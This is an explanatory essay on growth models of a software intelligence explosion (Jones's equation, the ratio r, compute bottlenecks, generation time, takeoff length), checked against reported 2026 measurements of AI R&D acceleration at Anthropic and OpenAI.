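Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple version in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. The ideas in two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The easiest ideas are now gone, so the next doubling takes six papers, which the two researchers write in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The number of researchers doubles each time, but the number of papers needed triples, so progress keeps slowing.

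Now suppose each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last: 2, then 3, then 4.5. The first doubling still takes two months, but the second takes one and a half and the third just over one. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so even an endless series would take only eight months in total. The two cases differ only in how quickly the problems get harder. If each doubling took exactly twice as many papers as the last, faster research would exactly offset the harder problems, and efficiency would grow at a steady rate.

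### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the general form in 1995 to describe technology in whole economies:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

For AI, A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work it can do on a given set of chips. The left-hand side is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The other two symbols describe what slows progress.

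λ (lambda) shows how well researchers work in parallel. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results, which economists call stepping on toes, so λ is normally below 1. At λ = 0.6, doubling the staff speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

β (beta) shows how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the software becomes four times as efficient, the same staff can improve it only half as fast in percentage terms.

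While humans do the research, L is a headcount, and a laboratory has to keep hiring to maintain its growth rate. Once AI does all of it, the labour available is the compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it, so L = C·A. Putting that into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If C stays fixed, the growth rate rises with A only when λ is greater than β, or in other words when λ/β is greater than 1. Eth and Davidson call this ratio r. It is also the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both quantities equal 1 at the border between acceleration and slowdown, but they differ everywhere else, so a value of one does not fit a formula for the other. Here r always means λ/β.

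If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 (Ord's exponent would be 1.1). Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ), or 0.933, times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the tenth takes about 16 days, and all ten take about seven and a half months. By then the software does about a thousand times as much work on the same chips. The table shows the results for other values of β, with λ still at 0.6 and the first doubling still taking a month.

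| β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain | Time to a billionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.81 | 4.7 months | 5.2 months | 5.3 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 7.5 months | 11 months | 13 months |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months | 20 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 1.07 | 14 months | 42 months | 98 months |

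Whether r is above or below 1 matters less at first than it does later. Raising r from 0.86 to 1.2 roughly halves the time to a thousandfold gain, but it cuts the time to a billionfold gain by a factor of more than seven. The length of the first doubling matters from the start, since halving it halves every figure in the row. A fizzle can therefore still be fast. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

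### Measuring r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. Eth and Davidson found that the efficiency of computer algorithms in general rose roughly 28% a year while the research workforce grew roughly 7%, which gives an r of about 4, but they warned readers not to rely on these figures. They gave more weight to image recognition, where the central estimate is 1.4 and the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

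These figures leave out the new abilities that software gains and the improvements laboratories make to a model after its main training, so Eth and Davidson raised their range to about 1 to 4. They then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while compute was growing quickly and researchers could run more and more experiments.

Newer work has not settled whether the true value is above or below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI, but the 90% range extends below 1 for two of them. To illustrate the possible speed, they average the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so if the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about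 17 months.

That λ is suspiciously high, because a value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is the opposite of stepping on toes. If r stayed the same but λ were 0.6, progress would take about three years to become ten times as fast. A forecast therefore needs separate values for λ and β, because how sharply progress accelerates depends on the difference between them, while their ratio determines only whether it accelerates.

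The growth rate of software efficiency is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of ten each year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Some estimates of r assume a factor of three. Because r compares growth rates, replacing three with ten would roughly double r.

But part of the measured progress may have come from extra chips. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used compute about 6 times as efficiently as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficiently in runs 30 times larger. As laboratories scaled up training, they got more out of the same design, and this gain appears in the statistics as better software. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of gains would disappear, so r would be lower than the historical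 figures suggest. Estimates should use values of r both above and below 1.

### The odds of fitting years of progress into one

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used the equation to simulate what would happen after full automation. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. Three years separated GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, from the first ChatGPT.

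The simulation starts when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks. Davidson and Houlden repeatedly drew four inputs at random from the ranges in this table.

| Input | Range | Median | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Surveys of AI researchers and a simple growth model |
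| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Image recognition, with adjustments |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates | 11 years | Comparison with how efficiently humans learn |
| p, the effect of extra labour on the pace | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | λ of 0.6, halved because compute gets half the credit |

Five AI researchers gave answers that imply an immediate speed-up of about 10 when asked for the total directly, and about 28 when asked about each source separately. The growth model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made the easy improvements.

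They started with the r of 1.4 measured for image recognition. They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also lets a laboratory train a more capable system, and raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They then reduced it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers with fixed hardware never reach a new scale, where they could make new easy discoveries. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 for the ideas that researchers will have used up by 2030, leaving 1.2. This chain of adjustments is fragile, since r would end well below 1 without the first doubling.

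Estimates of the limits of software are even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first fully automated researcher will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime. They think better data and learning methods could close that gap and then make training 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient than the brain's learning. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

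Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. With p and r at their medians, this factor is 0.966, so progress accelerates only slightly, and it begins to slow once r falls below 1. Most of the gain in speed therefore comes from the immediate speed-up.

A short calculation confirms this. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so on fixed chips, three years of total progress requires six years of software progress. If the initial pace held for a year, any speed-up above 6 would produce that much within the year. Their distribution for the initial speed-up gives every doubling between 2 and 32 the same probability, so the chance of a speed-up above 6 is 60%. Ten years of total progress would require a speed-up above 20, which has a 17% chance. The full simulation gave almost the same results, 57% and 18%, so the headline odds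 depend mainly on the assumed range of 2 to 32.

### Whether compute would hold AI researchers back

If a laboratory suddenly had a million brilliant AI researchers and no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for compute to run their experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson states this objection with a standard formula for combining two inputs:

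Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is cognitive labour, each set to 1 at today's level. The weight α (alpha) is 0.5, so compute and labour count equally. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. At 1 they are interchangeable, and below 0 each is indispensable.

Speed on fixed compute is greatest when K stays at 1 and L grows without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves Y = 0.5^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2 this is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even unlimited researchers would speed up progress at most about 32 times. The speed-up approaches that limit slowly. Multiplying labour by 900, as in Davidson and Houlden's starting point, gives a speed-up of about 10, and multiplying it by a million gives about 24.

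The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. It is about 100 times today's pace at −0.15, but only 6 times at −0.4 and 2 times at −1. Economists' estimates for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15. Critics of the explosion have used a figure for American manufacturing that corresponds to −0.4, and concluded that progress would stop accelerating before software became ten times as efficient. AI researchers also could not stay at the ceiling. Once extra labour stops helping, each doubling takes longer than the last because ideas keep getting harder to find.

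Davidson argues that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Economists estimated ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but automation would change it by many powers of ten. They also measured the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips.

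A critic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and that these need more compute as the models grow. Davidson replies that for a decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet progress did not slow. This is his best argument because it rests on what has already happened. He also finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, but this is only an intuition.

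Davidson expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0, which would slow the later stages of an explosion but have little effect on the early ones. He gives a 10–40% chance that, within a year, software improvements alone will have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 100,000. That would be about five years of progress at the recent rate.

### Evidence from AI companies' spending

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace compute in AI research, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They inferred this from how companies respond to changes in prices. If a company uses much more compute per employee when salaries rise relative to the cost of compute, the two are good substitutes, but if it hardly changes the mix, it needs both.

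Whitfill and Wu report the result as an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is above 1, an explosion is possible if λ/β also exceeds 1. When σ is below 1, compute eventually holds progress back, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

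They got opposite results from two versions of the calculation. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, so labour could replace compute easily. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models, σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

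The two versions give different results because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. As each calculation became much cheaper, companies bought far more compute per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that a single experiment near their size became more expensive, even relative to salaries. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that they needed them.

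The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year, although they needed to observe this number. The raw-compute result also depends on how they calculated compute prices. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1.

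The estimate depends most on whether small experiments reliably predict how large models will behave. If they do, AI researchers can work around a shortage of chips by running many small experiments. Otherwise, efficient algorithms won't solve the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and for the models being tested in the same proportion. A forecaster with no better evidence can do the calculation once with ρ = 0 and once with ρ = −0.4.

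### Generation time and the vertical line

The growth equation also treats improvement as continuous, as if every new idea immediately made the AIs doing the research better. But a laboratory has to train and test a new system before that system can do any research, and Ord shows that this delay changes the mathematics.

When r is above 1, the continuous equation makes A grow without limit as it approaches a particular date, shown as a vertical line on the graph. Ord replaces the equation with a series of steps, in which each generation adds a finite amount to A. If every generation takes six months, only ten fit into five years, so A is still finite after five years, however large the gains are.

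A vertical line therefore requires the generation time to shrink quickly toward zero. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985, in which AI researchers run on chips that they themselves keep making faster. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the generations took one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and there would be no vertical line. When generation times shrink fast enough, A can reach infinity even if each generation adds the same small amount.

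Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes unless the model itself also improved. Improving the main training takes months, and developing a new chipmaking technology can take decades.

Even with a minimum generation time, AI can grow faster than any exponential. Suppose each generation takes a month and adds the square of the current level, A. A rises from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth month. The growth factor keeps rising, although A is finite on every date. Ord finds a milder course plausible, in which growth speeds up while automation shortens the generation time, settles into a fast exponential when the generation time stops falling, and levels off as AI approaches some limit.

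Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which depends on both how long a generation takes and how much it improves the AI. If each generation takes six months and makes the AI four times as capable, the doubling time is three months. If later generations bring larger gains, the doubling time can fall toward zero while the generation time stays at six months.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which improvements feed back into research after a delay. If each gain eventually produces twice as much further gain and the development cycle takes six months, the extra progress can at most double every six months. Shortening the cycle can raise that limit, but adding researchers or compute cannot.

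AI might shorten the cycle by training its successors more efficiently. Eth and Davidson suggest that a laboratory with a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency could use part of it to train in a third of the time, and the remaining tenfold gain to build a more capable system. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulation, the odds barely changed. But their formula lets training time keep falling as progress accelerates, so they did not test what would happen at Ord's minimum.

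### Common mistakes

The first mistake is to treat a model's infinity as a forecast. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A would become infinite after about 15 months. The equation must stop being accurate before then, because chips have a maximum speed and some problems have to be solved in order. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real infinity. The useful output is the time needed for a chosen gain, such as seven and a half months for a thousandfold improvement.

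Even though infinity is impossible, the model can still describe growth well before it nears a limit. An exponential model, for example, accurately describes bacteria growing in a dish for many generations, until they run out of food. Some measures can also become infinite without implying unlimited ability. If an AI stops making errors on a set of tasks, its average time between errors becomes infinite, but it may still be worse than a person at everything else.

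Another mistake is to equate efficiency with ability. In the standard model, a thousandfold rise in A gives a laboratory a thousand times as many researchers, not researchers a thousand times as clever. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, under this model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

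Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency, which is how much AI can do with each unit of compute on the tasks it has mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it has mastered. If only efficiency improves, research has to wait for people to do the tasks AI can't, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion to happen.

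From recent data, Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations. That share rose from zero in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly to 85% in the fifth where it improved fastest. He counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, and including a shortage of compute for experiments or training would lower the odds.

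Equating efficiency with ability also distorts the comparison with merged humans. If a company can run a million copies of an AI that is as able as a good engineer, a merged engineer won't match their combined output, so she fails the parity test. But she may understand each copy's work perfectly well, since each is only as able as a good engineer. The oversight test becomes harder when the AI also gains abilities that she lacks.

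### From growth rates to takeoff length

To get a takeoff length from a growth model, someone must first decide how much progress separates human-level AI from AI far beyond it. Davidson and Houlden offer six years of progress at the recent rate as a reference point, which would equal a millionfold increase in training compute. By one estimate, a laboratory could then run a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. Each would outperform the best human experts by more than those experts outperform average ones.

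If software provides half of recent progress and compute stays fixed, the takeoff length is twice the years of progress required, divided by the speed-up in software. The table assumes a constant speed-up.

| Progress required, at the recent rate | Software progress 2 times as fast | 8 times as fast | 32 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 years | 9 months | 2 months |
| 6 years | 6 years | 18 months | 4.5 months |
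| 10 years | 10 years | 2.5 years | 7.5 months |

Companies will probably keep buying chips, which shortens the slow cases most. If compute kept growing at its recent rate, progress that would otherwise take six years at the lowest speed-up would take four. At a speed-up of 8, the same progress would take 16 months instead of 18.

The fast cases take longer if each generation of AI has a minimum length. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can now take three months or more. If every generation took at least three months and brought 18 months' worth of progress, six years' worth would take four generations and at least a year, so the 4.5 months in the table would be impossible.

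A shortage of compute would also lengthen the takeoff, but perhaps not by much. At ρ = −0.4, progress can be at most about 6 times as fast as today, and six years of progress would take two years at that speed. It would take longer in practice, because AI researchers would not reach that speed at once and ideas would keep getting harder to find.

The models therefore mostly predict a takeoff of months to a few years, which Bostrom classes as moderate. A takeoff of ten years or more is possible if automation speeds up research very little, if r is well below 1, or if far superhuman AI requires much more than six years' worth of progress. People could also choose to slow the takeoff down. Davidson and Houlden don't simulate this, so their odds apply only to a laboratory that goes ahead as fast as it can.

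## Checking the models against measured progress in AI companies

In growth models, the length of a takeoff depends mainly on how much AI speeds up software research at the start. Davidson and Houlden assumed a speed-up of between 2 and 32 times for a laboratory that has replaced all its human researchers with AI. No company has done that yet, but AI already does much of the work at the leading companies. In late 2026, new data appeared on how fast two of them were improving their models.

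### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It let the evaluator METR examine internal data and interview staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark results, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

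METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen about 29 points a year, up from about 15 between March 2024 and October 2025. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

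The 95% interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to do the analysis. With other reasonable choices, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations for that lower figure. The index scores for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores misleading.

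METR compared one company with its own past, so it could detect a change of pace but could not separate the effect of AI from that of any other changes made at the same time. A stronger design would compare similar research teams with and without AI, but no leading company is likely to allow that for a whole year.

Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers. A program can check whether code passes a test, but not whether a researcher was right to spend three weeks of compute on one idea and drop another. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's result may not carry over to more complex work for this reason. METR's evaluation of publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out the same month and concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were both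 improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

Outsiders cannot check all of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the missing evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

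One comparison between public and private statements has been published. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The private evidence therefore probably supports a figure near two, though it doesn't establish a precise one.

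### One jump or a faster trend

In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new family of models that scored well above the company's earlier models. A single jump like this can look like a faster trend. Suppose a woman saves £1,000 a month and also saves a £6,000 bonus in June. Her savings grow by £18,000 that year, or £1,500 a month, but by only £12,000 the next year unless she gets another bonus. Similarly, a company that trains one unusually large model may gain a year of progress at once and then continue at its old pace.

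The public models alone fit a single step at Mythos, with no other change, fairly well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone looking only at those models could argue for this, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out because they continue the steeper line. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

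But the data do not rule out a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader redrew METR's graph and found that it fitted well with a jump at Mythos and then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If that is right, the next year should bring about as much progress as 1.6 years did at the earlier rate. The reader also suspected that two of the unreleased models were versions of models Anthropic had already released, so the graph may have fewer independent data points than it shows.

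The choice of baseline raises a similar problem. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Several changes came within a few months, including more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. METR's baseline began before that shift was complete, so part of it may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI also found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a machine-learning test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Progress can therefore speed up on some kinds of work and not others, and it can speed up because people found a better method rather than because AI did the research.

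### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that causes other than AI had contributed more in late 2025. The 80% applies only to the acceleration, so if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. With AI's help alone, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure.

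That is a much larger effect than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If software accounts for half of progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double, since half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. Finding better software takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of software improvement rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that pace takes nine times the labour.

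Cotra allows for a smaller effect on software and gets a range of 4 to 9. She raises her estimate for today to about 10, because months of faster progress have used up the easier ideas. She compares this to each researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 from the company's internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. But such reports have been unreliable. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Output counts are not much more reliable. Anthropic reports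 that its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

If the figure of 12 is roughly right, it allows a rough test of the objection that a shortage of compute will hold AI research back. The formula Davidson used includes a measure, ρ, of how easily labour can replace compute. If labour becomes 12 times as productive, software improves 3.5 times as fast when ρ is 0, 3.0 times as fast when it is −0.2, and 2.6 times as fast when it is −0.4. These speed-ups are too close together for METR's data to distinguish, although the maximum possible speed-up differs enormously between the three cases. Only the harshest version of the objection, in which ρ is −1, looks doubtful. Software could then never improve more than twice as fast, but a doubling of the overall pace of progress would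 require software to improve about three times as fast. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion.

The measured pace surprised people who build growth models. Less than three months before METR's assessment, the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026 below 4%. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Lifland and colleagues now expect that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows the work. One surprise at one company is limited evidence, but it suggests the models underestimated the pace of progress.

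### What the loss records add

Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every word or word fragment, then averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct word or fragment, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

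Companies normally keep these figures secret, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published his company's record on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that developers needed a shared measure of progress for safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

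The change in rate is large enough to affect forecasts. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures, including about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate, but less than six months at the new one.

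Using seven in the estimate as the speed-up in AI progress would still be a mistake, because the measure behind it leaves out much of what makes models better. It would compress six years of progress into about ten months. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that even at a fixed loss, the capability index of models that anyone can download rose about half as fast as that of the best such models (95% interval 35% to 75%).

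The old rate was also low because OpenAI was making most of its progress outside pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mainly through later stages of training. Before that, loss had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, in 2022, to about 0.91 for GPT-4, in March 2023. That is a fall of 0.08 in a year or less, so the recent rate is at most about twice as fast. The factor of seven comes from comparing a burst of progress in pretraining with the slow period after GPT-4.

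A company that returns to a neglected method can also make several years of gains at once. If ideas for better pretraining had piled up while OpenAI worked on reasoning, and enough chips then became available to try them all, loss would drop steeply until the ideas ran out, even if AI had contributed nothing. OpenAI's record shows loss only by date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against the computation used in training, which would help to separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods.

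Some of the change could be a measurement error. Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but says that OpenAI admits to having little test data. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into fragments, which began with GPT-4o. If a model splits the same program into fewer fragments, each one is harder to predict, so its average loss per fragment can rise even if it understands the program equally well. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 divided text in the same way, so this problem does not affect the comparison between them.

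Anthropic's figures make it less likely that the whole fall is an error. On 4 December, its chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes a loss curve going back to the first Claude. Loss falls over time there too. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than earlier ones and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. The article also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, less than people tend to assume. This fits METR's view that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

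The two companies' pretraining loss levels are not comparable, because the companies use different test data and split text into tokens differently. But both records show that pretraining was still improving in late 2026. This counts against forecasts that depend on AI progress stalling soon, though neither record gives a reliable figure for how much faster AI as a whole is improving.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

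A doubled pace could fade once companies stop adding chips and staff. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI contributed enough to keep progress accelerating without such additions. They estimated in September that this "self-sustaining acceleration" would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual gain had been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, but it was rising.

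At the threshold, AI's help exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If each index point takes 15% more research than the last, a productivity gain of 15% per point keeps the pace of progress steady, but with a gain of only 9%, progress slows.

Anthropic's doubled pace is consistent with the estimate of 9%. Progress can accelerate below the threshold while a company keeps adding compute and people or uses AI in more of its research. The threshold determines only whether AI's contribution alone would sustain the acceleration.

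Data published since September have probably narrowed the gap. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. Converted by Cotra's method, that means researchers were about twice as productive as they would have been without AI. METR's figures for the autumn, converted the same way, imply that they were about six times as productive, and the staff themselves report twelve. Anthropic's index rose about 14.5 points in half a year, so each point added about 8% to productivity if the true figure is six and about 13% if it is twelve. Both rates are below 15%, but the higher one is close enough that, given ordinary errors in the data, the true rate could be above it.

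The threshold is uncertain because it comes from a model with several poorly measured inputs. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also warn that AI could become much better at improving AI without a matching gain in other work. The loop could then accelerate inside a laboratory while its products improved more slowly in fields such as medicine or engineering. Takeoff means AI becoming far better than humans in general, so forecasters should not assume that faster AI research shortens it by the same factor.

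### Low, middle and high values

These measurements are useful for estimating takeoff length when expressed as the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that a company makes in one calendar year. A reasonable middle value is 2, METR's overall conclusion. The low value is 1.3, the bottom of the range that METR would not find surprising. It is also about the value that would result from AI's contribution alone if the figure for all developers, 1.4, were correct and AI caused 80% of the increase. The high value is 3, the top of METR's range.

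Davidson and Houlden used six years of progress at the recent rate as their reference point for far superhuman AI. The table shows how long that much progress would take if the pace stayed constant, and how much faster software must be improving if it normally supplies half of all progress. On a fixed stock of chips, software would have to supply all of the progress, so the times in the last column are longer.

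| Value | Years of earlier progress per year | Implied speed-up in software | Time for six years of progress if compute keeps growing | Time on fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Middle | 2 | 3 | 3 years | 4 years |
| High | 3 | 5 | 2 years | 2.4 years |

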